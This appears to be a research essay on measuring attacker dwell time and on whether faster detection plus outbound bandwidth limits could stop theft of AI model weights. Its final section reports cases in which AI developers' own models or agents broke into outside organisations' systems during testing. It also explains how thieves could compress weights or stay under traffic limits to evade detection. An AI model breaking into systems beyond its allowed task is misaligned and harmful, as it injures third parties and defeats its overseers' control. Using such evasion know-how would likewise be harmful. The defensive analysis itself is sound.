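The defender can no longer find any spies, yet his mean dwell time has improved by a third and the median has hardly changed. The distortion is therefore worse with a mixture of intruders than in the simple model, because mean dwell time can improve when detection gets worse.

Dwell time works better against intruders who never leave voluntarily, such as Volt Typhoon, which kept its access for years in case of a crisis. With e at zero, the defender eventually finds everyone and the mean is 1/d, or 400 days if d is 0.0025. Halving d doubles the mean to 800 days, so the measure correctly reflects worse detection, but only after a long delay. If intrusions have been starting at a steady rate for many years, the number of detections halves at once, but the average dwell time of detected cases is still 400 days in the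 first days after the change. A year later it is about 445. The number of detections therefore gives an earlier warning, although it would also fall if fewer attackers broke in.

The chance of detection changes during an intrusion. An intruder is easier to notice while he is breaking in, moving between machines or copying files than while he waits. In the extreme case, if a company's software could catch intruders only during their first ten days, the company would never record a dwell time above ten days, whether it caught 90% of them or 5%.

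Finally, the model assumes that nobody discovers an intrusion after the intruder has left. A company that keeps its logs long enough can discover one later, and then the figure changes in the opposite direction.

### How finding old intrusions raises the figure

The ten invented dwell times used earlier (1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 13, 20, 45, 120 and 400 days) have a median of 11 days and a mean of 62. Suppose the company also searches its old records that year and discovers three more intrusions, which have lasted 500, 700 and 900 days. The median rises to 20 days and the mean to 209, so both figures look worse even though the security team has found more intrusions.

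The police notifications of 2017 raised the median dwell time for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2018* (2018) reports a rise from 106 days to 175, though ITWeb gave a slightly lower starting figure. In Computer Weekly's *Average attacker dwell time nearly six months for EMEA, study shows*, Stuart McKenzie, a vice-president at Mandiant, said that more old intrusions, active for several hundred days, had come to light. He welcomed this, "but it increases the dwell-time statistic".

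In the same year, the median dwell time for intrusions that victims in the region found themselves fell from 83 days to 24.5. In the 44% of cases where an outsider told them, the median was 305 days. The combined median rose by 65% (Computer Weekly's "40%" is a mistake), and someone who saw only that figure would have concluded that the region's defenders were getting worse.

Old intrusions may not explain the whole rise. Computer Weekly also lists a greater variety of attackers, more discoveries of existing break-ins to industrial control systems, and fewer victims of destructive malware calling in investigators. Victims notice destructive malware quickly, so having fewer of those cases would have raised the median even if nobody had found any old intrusions.

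A backlog of old intrusions can also make the next year look better than it was. Summerfield, writing in Financier Worldwide, reports that the share of Mandiant's cases that had lasted more than 700 days fell from 21% in 2017 to 12% in 2018. He also cites Mandiant's view that ransomware and cryptocurrency miners had increased the number of short cases. But cases of 30 days or less rose only from 28% to 31%, which would have lowered the share of old cases only to about 20%. The rest of the fall could have happened because many old intrusions had already been found, because investigators looked for fewer of them, or because Mandiant had different clients. A company that stops searching its old records will also see its share of long cases fall.

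### Intrusions with only a minimum length

Medical researchers have a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Doctors know only that these patients survived longer than the trial, so statisticians call their survival times censored. The disease would look deadlier than it is if researchers left these patients out or treated the last day of the trial as the day they died. Survival analysis instead counts each of them as at risk up to the last day doctors know they were alive, and doesn't assume a date of death.

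The method suits intrusions for which investigators can give only an earliest or latest possible start date. If the company with the ten invented cases keeps its logs for 90 days and no other evidence survives, it will record its two longest cases as "at least 90 days".

| Treatment of the two longest cases | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| True lengths (120 and 400 days) | 11 days | 62 days |
| Left out | 7.5 days | 12.5 days |
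| Counted as exactly 90 days | 11 days | 28 days |
| Survival analysis | 11 days | No estimate |

Survival analysis gives the right median and shows that 20% of intrusions lasted longer than 90 days. It doesn't estimate the mean, because the logs contain no evidence of how much longer those intrusions lasted.

Unfound intrusions are a harder problem because a company doesn't know which of its machines an intruder has entered, whereas a doctor running a clinical trial knows who joined it. Statisticians call data truncated when some cases are missing altogether, and no analysis of the recorded cases can account for the missing ones without an assumption about them.

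Insurers make such an assumption when they estimate claims for accidents that nobody has reported yet. They arrange past claims in a table, with a row for each quarter in which accidents happened and a column for each quarter of delay before the report. The old rows are nearly complete, so they show what share of claims usually arrives within a year, and insurers use that share to fill in the recent rows. If 80% usually arrive within a year and a year-old quarter has produced 400 claims, insurers expect 500 in total.

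Avanzi and colleagues applied this method to their breach notices from eight US states. At least 80% of breaches reached the state's attorney general within a year of happening, and 90% within a year and a half. The raw counts fell after 2020, but the number rose once the researchers added the notices they still expected. They also allowed for growing delays. The time for notices of California's larger breaches to reach 65% of the total grew from two quarters in early 2012 to three in late 2021, so the old pattern would have given too low an estimate.

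Mandiant could do the same with intrusions, using the date of first compromise for the rows and the dwell time for the columns, to estimate how many intrusions that began in 2025 will be found in later years. But the estimate would leave out intrusions that are never found, because the pattern in the old rows comes only from intrusions that somebody eventually found.

### Filling in missing dates

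Breach notices often omit the date of the breach or the date of its discovery. Xu and Nguyen (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks*, collected 2,123 notices that organisations filed with California's attorney general between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 36.65% lacked one of the two dates. For the rest, the time to identification, from breach to discovery, had a median of 20 days, a mean of 102 and a maximum of 3,140.

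Xu and Nguyen estimated the missing discovery times from the time between breach and notification, which was missing from only 11% of notices. Breaches that take long to discover also take long to report. They modeled this link with a copula, a function that describes how two quantities depend on each other, separately from how each is distributed. They fitted it to the 910 notices from 2012 to 2018 that contained both times.

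Another 392 notices from those years included only the time to notification. For each of these, the researchers generated 5,000 times to identification that fitted the known time to notification, and used the average. For each of the 203 notices with neither time, they generated 5,000 pairs of times from the whole distribution and used the average of each time. They compared the results with those of two standard methods for filling in missing data.

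| Method for filling the gaps, 2012–2018 notices | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Copula | 41 days | 98 days |
| Kalman smoothing (interpolates over time) | 51 days | 89 days |
| Chained equations (predict each gap from the other values) | 32 days | 124 days |

The 20-day median isn't directly comparable because it also includes notices from 2019 and 2020. But the recorded median was at most 36 days in every year from 2012 to 2018, so it was also at most 36 days for those years combined. The copula and Kalman smoothing therefore raised the median.

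Part of that rise probably comes from the method. Recorded times are heavily skewed, so the average of 5,000 generated values is close to the mean of about 100 days, far above the typical time. The 203 notices without either time all received a value of about that size, and they make up more than an eighth of the total.

Xu and Nguyen preferred the copula because it led to better predictions for 2019 and 2020. In 73% of cases its predicted distribution was closer to the true time to identification than the one based on chained equations. They could check this only for notices that contained a true time, so they couldn't test whether the copula fills the gaps correctly.

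The method also assumes that, among organisations with the same time to notification, those that omitted a date discovered their breaches about as quickly as the others. That may well be false, because an organisation whose logs don't go back to the start of the intrusion has a good reason to leave the date blank, and its true time to discovery would be higher than the model's estimate. The model also covers only breaches that somebody found and reported, so it doesn't help with intrusions that nobody has found.

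Xu and Nguyen advise insurers to use a high percentile rather than rely on the mean. In their model, 95% of breaches in 2019 took less than 457 days to identify, and 95% of those in 2020 took less than 324.

### Overlap between detectors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them, and then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the second catch contains few marked fish, the lake must hold many that neither catch included. The estimate is

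total = (first catch × second catch) / fish in both

The method is called capture-recapture, and in principle it also works for intrusions if a company has two independent ways of detecting them. If the security software finds 40, an outside monitoring firm finds 30 and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The two lists together contain 58 intrusions, which leaves an estimated 42 that neither found.

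*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) uses capture-recapture to estimate how many ransomware attacks hit Dutch businesses between 2019 and 2023. It combines three sources of data, including police reports, and compares its estimates with national surveys of victims. Ransomware suits the method because separate organisations collect lists of victims for their own reasons. But a business whose files are locked knows that it has an intruder, so such a study estimates how many victims don't report an attack, not how many don't notice one.

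The weak point in estimating unnoticed intrusions is the assumption that the detectors are independent, because an intruder noisy enough for one is usually noisy enough for the other. Suppose 200 intruders break in, half of them noisy and half quiet, and each of two detectors independently catches 50% of the noisy ones and 2% of the quiet ones. Each list has 52 names, and about 25 are on both. The formula gives a total of 108, which leaves out almost all of the 100 quiet intruders. With three lists, researchers can test whether some of them overlap more than they would by chance, but adding lists does not reveal intruders that none of the detectors can see.

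M-Trends can't supply the overlap, because Mandiant credits each intrusion to whoever found it first. Once a victim finds and removes an intruder, nobody learns whether the police would have called later. The attacker's own list of victims would be a better second list. If the police seized a server on which a group kept the names of 50 victims, and ten of them already knew about the break-in, we would estimate that victims had detected about 20% of that group's intrusions. The estimate might not hold for a more careful group that left no such server to seize.

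### What outside reports reveal

In 2025, outside bodies notified the victims in 34% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated. That share excludes intrusions that neither victims nor outsiders find, so it does not measure how much victims overlook.

The model's daily chance of detection, d, can be split into 0.0015 for the victim and 0.0010 for outsiders, so outsiders report 40% of detected intrusions. If intruders never leave, somebody eventually finds every intrusion. If intruders leave at a rate of 1% a day, victims and outsiders together find 20% of intrusions, and at 10% a day they find only 2%. The outsiders' share of detected intrusions is the same in all three cases because the rate at which intruders leave cancels out.

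The share also depends on who hires investigators. In *M-Trends 2018*, Mandiant assumed that organisations that had missed an intrusion would be less confident about investigating it themselves, so Mandiant's cases would include too many intrusions that outsiders had reported.

Dwell times for intrusions that outsiders reported are more informative. In the Asia-Pacific region in 2017, the median was 320.5 days for intrusions that victims found themselves and 1,088 days for those that outsiders reported. For half of the victims whom outsiders alerted, an intruder had been present for about three years or longer without their own monitoring detecting it. Many similar intrusions probably existed that no outsider knew about. These figures show that intruders could go unnoticed for years, but not how common this was.

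Criminal trade in stolen data can also provide outside evidence of intrusions. In *The Dark Web and Capital Markets*, Brau, Itkonen and colleagues (2025) found that activity on the dark web, where criminals trade anonymously, rises before companies disclose breaches. They take this as a sign that many breaches happen substantially earlier than reported. Some of those companies may already have known about the breach but not yet disclosed it, in which case the delay was in disclosure rather than detection. A foreign intelligence service has no reason to sell the files it steals, so its intrusions would leave no such trace.

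### Searching old records

Intrusions that ended undetected can still be found if somebody recorded enough at the time and later learns what to look for. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras of the security company Symantec did this in 2012 for zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that nobody has publicly disclosed. They point out in *Before We Knew It* that data on such attacks is generally available only after somebody discovers them.

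Bilge and Dumitras used records of when files, harmless or malicious, had arrived on 11 million computers around the world. Once a flaw was public and researchers had identified the malicious files that exploited it, Bilge and Dumitras could search the records for earlier copies of those files. If a copy had arrived before the disclosure, they had found a zero-day attack, one that was under way before the public knew of the flaw.

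Researchers found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited in zero-day attacks between 2008 and 2011, 11 of which were not previously known to have been targets. Dark Reading's *Zero-Day Attacks Long-Lived, Presage Mass Exploitation* reports that the attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days.

The 312 days measure how long attackers had been using a flaw anywhere in the world. They aren't a dwell time, because an attack may have lasted a day at one victim and a year at another. The 18 flaws are a minimum, since the search could find only attacks that left a file on the computer and used a flaw somebody had since disclosed. The Register (2012) reports that the data came from customers who had opted in to Symantec's data collection, so the search excluded victims without its software. Attackers also seem to have used these flaws sparingly before disclosure,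 as the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times afterward. Most of the computers that an attacker might have targeted therefore never held a file from the early attacks.

Whenever researchers publish the traces of a newly discovered group, a company can search its own records in the same way, as far back as its logs go. A search that finds nothing is good evidence that the group's known methods were not used against the company. It is weak evidence that the company has avoided a group that changes its servers and malware for every victim, as the BRICKSTORM intruders did.

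### Intruders with a known start date

Red team tests avoid the problem of missing cases because the testers know the intrusion happened even if the defenders never notice it. In 2024, CISA described a test in which its team imitated a state intruder at a large US federal agency without warning the defenders. The exercise took about eight months of 2023, and CISA spent the last three helping the agency improve its detection.

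The team first got in through a known flaw that the agency had not fixed on a web server. It then used a phishing email to gain access to a workstation on the separate Windows network, where it found a file of administrators' passwords. With these it took over the whole Windows network, then entered the systems of other government organisations that the agency trusted. Once it had reached its main goals, the team switched to a wider and often cruder set of tools to attract attention. These attracted too little, and five months into the test CISA told the defenders that the team was there.

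The agency's software had detected and quarantined several of the team's tools, including the first phishing file, but staff didn't always review the alerts. System administrators spent weeks looking into strange behaviour on the network without telling the security team, while the testers watched them and moved their tools elsewhere. If the agency had measured time to detect up to the software's alert, it might have reported a short time for an intrusion that nobody there understood until CISA explained it.

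The test team had also changed the dates on its files and scheduled tasks, and the agency's analysts trusted those dates and misjudged when the break-in had happened. CISA notes that other timestamps for the same files would have looked abnormal if anyone had checked them. In a real case, the wrong date could have gone into the statistics.

A single test can put a limit on d. If the team was inside for 150 days and the defenders had a 2% chance of noticing it each day, they would have missed it for the whole period only about 5% of the time. Their real chance was therefore probably below 2% a day, so such an intruder would go undetected for at least 50 days on average. The test can't show how far below 2% the chance was.

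Survival analysis works properly with several tests, because the undetected cases are on record. If defenders face ten tests of 150 days each and catch only four teams, after 20, 40, 60 and 80 days, the mean dwell time of the detected teams is 50 days. With real attackers, that would be the only figure available. But the detected teams were inside for 200 days in total and the six undetected teams for 900, so the defenders made four detections in 1,100 days of intrusion, or one every 275 days. With only four detections, the true average could be anywhere from about 110 to 1,000 days.

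Tests alone can't show how many real intruders there are, and testers may be easier or harder to catch than real intruders. CISA's team left the system logs intact so that the defenders could investigate afterwards, which a real spy might not do. A company could estimate its total number of intruders by dividing the number it has found by the share of testers it catches. If it had found ten and caught 40% of testers, the estimate would be 25. The estimate doesn't indicate how many spies there are if the company has found only criminals.

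If a company has never found a spy, dividing the number found by the detection rate gives zero whatever the rate, but the rate still affects how reassuring that zero is. A company that catches 40% of spies would miss all of five spies about 8% of the time. If it catches only 10%, it would miss all of ten about a third of the time.

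## Whether faster detection would stop the theft of model weights

To stop an intruder from getting a complete copy of its model weights, an AI developer has to detect him and cut him off before the copying finishes. In Schwartau's terms, detection time plus reaction time must be shorter than protection time. For weights, protection time is the time the intruder needs to reach the file plus the time he needs to copy it out. The time to reach the file is hard to predict, but the copying time is the file's size divided by the transfer rate.

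### How long the copy takes

Copying time is the size of the file divided by the speed of the outgoing connection. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second the copy takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

| Outgoing speed | 1 terabyte | 3.6 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 3.3 days |
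| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 33 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 333 days |

The larger size comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), which assumes a model like GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) of two bytes each. A reader commenting on Rinberg's *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) gives a similar estimate for leading models, 1 to 10 terabytes. The reader cites Elon Musk as the source for the sizes of his company xAI's models: Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion parameters, which the reader converts to between 1.5 and 3 terabytes, and Grok 5 will have 6 trillion. Estimates are uncertain partly because models can be stored in different formats. Developers commonly run their models in a compressed form that takes up half or a quarter of the space, according to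 a 2024 report by RAND, a US research institute, which Brown and colleagues cite.

At 10 megabits per second, a thief would finish copying one terabyte in 9.3 days, while defenders took 14 days to detect the median intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 cases. Even at 1 megabit per second, the copy would take about 93 days, less than the median of 122 days for espionage intrusions. Only the larger file at the slowest speed would take longer than 122 days.

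Some thieves would be caught before they finished copying, since half of the detected spies were found sooner than the median. If espionage dwell times follow the lognormal distribution assumed earlier, defenders would find about 5% of spies within 9.3 days, 43% within 93 days and 74% within 333 days. A developer's real chances are probably worse, because these shares leave out spies who are never found. The calculation also assumes that the thief starts copying on his first day and that the defender stops him on the day of detection.

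Intrusions at ordinary companies are only a rough guide to how long an intruder needs to reach the weights. In the cases behind Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), intruders first targeted Active Directory, the Windows system that controls accounts and permissions, a median of 3.4 hours after getting in. Mandiant's red teams, as mentioned earlier, need five to seven days on average to reach their objectives. An AI developer can add barriers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a rule under which an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. But even if such barriers delayed an intruder by a month, the intruder could still finish copying the weights over a one-gigabit connection on day 31, a quarter of the median dwell time in espionage cases.

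### How quickly data leaves

Besides discovery times, Farhang and Grossklags looked for the time intruders took to get data out. Only 44 incidents in their database had a usable entry for this, and only five of those gave an exact time.

| Incident | Time until data left | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | 2 days | "Days" |
| July 2011 | 7 days | 10 days |
| July 2013 | 2 days | 15 days |
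| November 2013 | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| April 2015 | 2 months | 1 year |

In the four cases with exact figures for both exfiltration and detection, the data left between three days and ten months before anyone noticed. Farhang and Grossklags call the comparison "very preliminary", and it has a selection bias that more cases wouldn't fix. If a defender catches an intruder before any data is copied, the incident has no exfiltration time and can't appear in the table. The sample therefore consists almost entirely of successful thefts, and it can't show how many intruders were caught in time.

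VERIS also counts the time until the first data leaves, which is too early an endpoint for weights. With customer records, even the first file may be a serious loss, but a thief who has the first gigabyte of a weight file still has almost all of it left to copy.

Recent figures from incident responders share both problems, but they cover many more cases. Across the 661 cases in its 2026 report, Sophos found that data left 78.83 hours after the attack began and only 1.87 hours before detection. Sophos (2025) gave medians of 72.98 hours and 2.7 hours for three types of attack. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), based on more than 750 major incidents, found that the fastest attackers went from first access to exfiltration in 72 minutes, four times as fast as the year before. Defenders may therefore have very little time, but this figure doesn't measure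 how much they usually have.

The gap of 1.87 hours means that victims noticed the theft almost at once, but an AI developer shouldn't count on detecting one as quickly. Of the organisations in Sophos's data, 84% had fewer than 1,000 employees, and many of the attackers were ransomware gangs, who copy the data first and then lock the victim's files. Locking the files may have alerted those victims to the theft, and a spy wouldn't do that.

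Suppose a developer notices the copying after 1.87 hours and then needs 31 hours to contain it, the average in CrowdStrike's 2019 survey. The outgoing transfer speed determines whether the thief can copy all of a one-terabyte file in that time.

| Outgoing speed | Copied by detection | Copied by containment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 84% | All |
| 100 megabits per second | 8% | All |
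| 10 megabits per second | 0.8% | 15% |
| 1 megabit per second | 0.08% | 1.5% |

Ordinary detection and an ordinary response would be good enough at 10 megabits per second, and useless at a gigabit.

### Limiting the outgoing connection

Developers can partly control how fast weights could be copied out by setting an outbound bandwidth limit (or egress limit), which caps how much data may leave the computers that hold them. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues explain the appeal in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026): if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no thief can have stolen more than that, however they got in. Most security measures, by contrast, depend on guessing the attacker's method.

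A limit on uploads must still let through the model's answers to customers, which leave by the same connection a thief would use. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, depends on those answers being small compared with the weights. It uses the rule of thumb that developers train a model on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) for each parameter. Suppose customers then put about as many tokens through the model as it saw in training, and a tenth of those are answers. The model would output about two tokens, or four bytes, per parameter. Since a parameter takes up one or two bytes, the model would send out only two to four times its own size over its whole working life. If the developer could compress the answers tenfold, it could cap total uploads below the size of the weights, and a thief could never get a complete copy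 through the connection, even if nobody detected the theft.

Greenblatt gave this strong version about a 25% chance of working cheaply against anyone who can't get past the data centre's physical security. He gave limits about a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence. He added that he is not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post.

Later estimates of traffic support the weaker version. Rinberg guesses that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day, roughly the size he assumes for a leading model's weights. Over a year, that is hundreds of times the size of the weights, compared with two to four times in Greenblatt's estimate. Rinberg's figure covers all of OpenAI's models, while Greenblatt's covers only a developer's most capable one. Still, a popular model probably produces far too much text for a lifetime cap, so its developer can only use a limit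 to delay the thief.

How long the thief waits depends on how well the developer compresses the model's answers. The first two columns below give figures from Rinberg's post. The other two use a formula from Brown and colleagues, who assume that the thief faces the same chance p of detection every day, so the probability of finishing a copy that takes T days is (1 − p)^T. They set p at 0.1% because they assume attackers would adjust their activity to keep it low.

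| Treatment of the answers | Days to copy the weights | Thief finishes if p is 0.1% | p needed to stop nine thieves in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.9% | 90% |
| Compressed by a language model | 5 | 99.5% | 37% |
| Compressed by a model adapted to the subject | 10 | 99% | 21% |
| Also rewritten more briefly | 20 | 98% | 11% |
| Reduced to ten yes-or-no answers | 250 | 78% | 0.9% |

The scheme in the last row is a hope for the future. A weak model outside the protected area attempts an answer, then asks the strong model yes-or-no questions about it. Rinberg stresses that the scheme works for only some questions and isn't ready for use.

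The defenders in CISA's test probably had less than a 2% chance a day of noticing the testers. At 2% a day, a thief who needs 20 days to copy the weights would finish two times out of three, while one who needs 250 days would almost never finish. Bandwidth limits could therefore make even slow detection enough to stop the theft, but only if they are much tighter than present traffic seems to allow.

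The days in the table are a worst case for the defender, because they assume that the thief takes over the whole connection. One reader of Rinberg's post objected that somebody would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. A careful thief could use only the gap between normal traffic and the limit. If normal traffic is one terabyte a day and the limit is 20% higher, he can take 0.2 terabytes a day and needs five days instead of one. Rinberg agreed that this gap matters. But the limit can't be too close to normal traffic, or customers will lose service whenever demand jumps.

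Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules. It called them "preliminary" and more experimental than its other new controls. Anthropic expected that the limits would eventually be low enough to make it "very difficult" to get the weights out before being detected, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems. To set a limit, its staff first had to find out which data was leaving and why, which Anthropic said improved its detection and response. The company also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, includes a more recent section on the security of model weights.

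### Ways round the limit

Brown and colleagues estimate that a thief could also shrink a model by 16 to 100 times with little lasting damage, because he can repair it afterwards with further training. A company that runs a model for customers can't do this, so the usual figures for compression are much lower. At 1 megabit per second, sending Brown's 3.6-terabyte file would take 21 days instead of 333 if it were compressed 16 times, and a little over three days if it were compressed 100 times. Sixteenfold compression by the thief would cancel most of the twentyfold gain that, by Rinberg's figures, the defender gets from compressing the answers.

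How well this works on the largest models is uncertain. Brown and colleagues ran their full tests on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than the model they worry about. The smaller model lost hardly any accuracy, while the larger one lost a good deal even though it was compressed less, but it also got much less retraining. They also found signs that bigger models compress more easily, but didn't test repaired versions of those models.

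Their estimates assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. If so, a defender who stops the copying at 60% keeps the thief from getting most of the model's value, provided that the thief can't come back for the rest. Greenblatt suggested regularly rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces copied at different times wouldn't fit together. Brown and colleagues tried a version of this and found that an attacker could largely undo it.

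Limits on outgoing traffic do little to protect small files. Some organisations adapt a public model with a private add-on file, which Rinberg puts at 10 to 200 megabytes. If normal traffic is a gigabyte a day, a thief could copy a 100-megabyte add-on in 2.4 hours. Checks on the model's answers have a similar weakness. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes testing whether the model would have given each answer, which restricts how much data a thief can hide in the text. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) concludes that such checks could adequately slow the bulk theft of weights but wouldn't prevent the loss of small secrets.

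None of these measures would stop somebody who can walk out with a hard drive. Karvonen (2024) points out in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* that weights must leave either physically or through the internet connection, and an upload limit covers only the internet route. Greenblatt's answer was a building with one entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff who work in groups of five and watch each other. Anthropic's 2025 standard is meant to protect against theft by employees without access to the systems that process the weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have such access or can request it, although they are the employees best placed to copy the file. The standard also excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, so it wasn't meant to stop the attackers behind the 122-day median.

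An AI developer that sells its model through a cloud provider also keeps weights on the provider's machines, and has to trust the provider's building, staff and logs. The critical post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage teams must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic says that partners must have equivalent security controls, including audit logs, protection against insiders and approval of access. The list doesn't include bandwidth limits, though it may not be complete. If the theft happens on the provider's side, the evidence is in the provider's logs, and the developer's time to detect may depend on the provider's analysts.

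An intruder might also run the model where it is, without copying anything. Greenblatt considers this much less bad than losing the weights because the developer can end it, but thinks it could still cause huge problems. Faster detection helps here because each day saved gives the intruder one less day of use.

### What late detection is worth

A developer that discovers a theft after the thief has the whole file can't get it back, but can still stop him from taking the next model. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months, and a spy copies each one as soon as it is ready. If the developer finds the spy after 14 days, he will usually have only the model that existed when he arrived. If it takes 393 days, the average for the BRICKSTORM intrusions, he will probably have three more. Dwell time is therefore a reasonable guide to how many more models a thief will take, though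 a poor guide to whether the first theft succeeds.

A developer can usually close a theft route quickly once somebody knows about it. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had misused an access key, and it contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the path had been open for several weeks. To close the route, the developer has to know which one the thief used, and that depends on old logs. Sophos found that some firewalls keep their logs for only seven days by default, and a few for only 24 hours. A copy that took 9.3 days would run longer than either period, so investigators might not be able to tell whether the thief had the whole file.

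Knowing who has the model is harder. Sophos couldn't attribute 84% of its data-theft cases to any known group, and describes intruders who enter quietly, take what they want and leave. Criminals tend to reveal themselves later, though spies, as noted earlier, do not. In nearly half of the ransomware cases with confirmed theft, the data appeared in public within 19.5 days.

Brown and colleagues suggest that developers hide a signature in each copy of the weights recording when and where it was made, so that a stolen copy could be traced to the server it came from. Adding the signature takes few resources, and it survived further training in their tests, though they didn't test it against a thief who tries to remove it. Somebody also has to get hold of the stolen weights to read the signature, which may happen if a criminal sells them but is unlikely if a government keeps them on its own servers.

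Governments have the most use for a late warning. Anthropic points out that whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and safeguards. A government unaware of the theft may go on assuming that only vetted customers can use the model's most dangerous abilities. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, a warning soon after the theft would give the owners of important systems some time to look for those flaws first. The warning becomes less useful as the thief puts the model to work, so a week's delay does less harm than a year's. A thief who compressed the weights heavily has to repair them before making full use of the model, which gives the defenders a little more time.

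### The case for putting prevention first

The sceptic from earlier could accept all of this and still put prevention first, because late detection comes after the main loss. Rinberg argues that even early detection doesn't help if an attacker can take the entire model in one operation, because the weights are gone before the defenders can respond. Sophos concludes from ordinary break-ins that "prevention still beats detection", both in results and in effort. The victims of those break-ins could restore their systems afterwards, so the argument is stronger for stolen weights, which nobody can take back.

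The sceptic is right about a developer with a fast, open connection. This example assumes a one-terabyte file, leaves out the time needed to reach it, and uses the detection and containment times given earlier, which total about 33 hours.

| Developer's choice | Protection time | Detection plus response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing (1 gigabit per second) | 2.2 hours | 33 hours | −31 hours |
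| Detect and respond ten times faster | 2.2 hours | 3.3 hours | −1 hour |
| Cut the outgoing speed tenfold | 22 hours | 33 hours | −11 hours |
| Do both | 22 hours | 3.3 hours | +19 hours |

Neither faster detection nor a bandwidth limit saves the file alone, but together they save it comfortably. A bandwidth limit counts as prevention, but without detection it only delays the theft, which takes three months at 1 megabit per second. Rinberg also describes limits as buying time for detection and response. In a reply to readers of the post, Rinberg suggests that if a state seized the whole data centre, a limit combined with hardware that destroys itself when opened might give the owner time to take the machines back.

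Some preventive measures work without monitoring, such as deleting spare copies of the weights or keeping them off connected machines. A developer that kept every remaining copy offline would have little use for measuring time to detect a network theft. But it couldn't sell access to the model over the internet, because that requires at least one copy on a connected machine.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about quantities that only developers can measure. Greenblatt's main uncertainty is the ratio of outgoing text to the size of the weights, and he says that the labs have the figures. If a developer's compressed text amounts to a hundredth of the weight file a day, the thief needs more than three months to send out the weights uncompressed, and faster detection could be decisive. If it amounts to the whole file every few hours, the sceptic is right. A developer would also need to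 know how far its own largest model can be compressed before it stops being worth stealing, and tests on small models can't show that.

A red team could test this directly by copying out a dummy file the size of the model weights, as fast as the bandwidth limit allows, without the defenders being told. If the defenders regularly stopped the copying with most of the file still inside, the claim that only prevention counts would be wrong for that developer's network. If the red team regularly finished, tightening the limit would have to come before speeding up alerts. The result would apply only to theft over the network, since an employee with a drive or an engineer at the cloud host could take the weights without using the limited connection.

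## Which versions of the measures could serve an AI developer

Besides testing itself with a dummy file and hired testers, a developer can measure how it has done in real incidents. Four incidents at AI companies have public dates detailed enough to compare. In the last three, the intruder was the company's own model, which broke into other organisations' systems while the company was training or testing it.

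### Incident dates at AI companies

| Incident | Start | Discovery | Who found it | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into OpenAI's internal forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023, exact date not public | Not public | Staff and board in April 2023, public on 4 July 2024 |
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face between 13 and 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face's monitoring, then OpenAI's investigation of an alert | Public on 16 July (Hugging Face) and 21 July (OpenAI) |
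| Break-ins by Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April 2026 | 24 July | Anthropic, by searching old test records | Victims from 27 July, public on 30 July |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent | 19 June 2026 (18 June UTC) | By 12 August | OpenAI, by searching old records | Victim on 10 September, public on 24 September |

The forum intrusion is the only one of the four in which an outsider attacked the AI company, and it has the fewest public dates. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the hackers took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from staff posts but didn't get into the systems where the company builds its models. *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (ITPro, 2024) places the break-in early in the year. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI told its employees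 in April 2023 but not the public, which learned of the intrusion from The New York Times at least 14 months later. Outsiders can't work out the dwell time from these dates, because they would be the same whether OpenAI found the hackers within an hour or after three months.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates its earliest break-ins to April. The company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and had found all three incidents by the next day. An incident on 1 April would have gone unnoticed for 114 days, and one on 30 April for 85. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to the break-ins. The two victims it reached had not detected anything. A form that asks only whether detection was internal or external would correctly record these as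 internal, but would omit that another company's announcement prompted the search.

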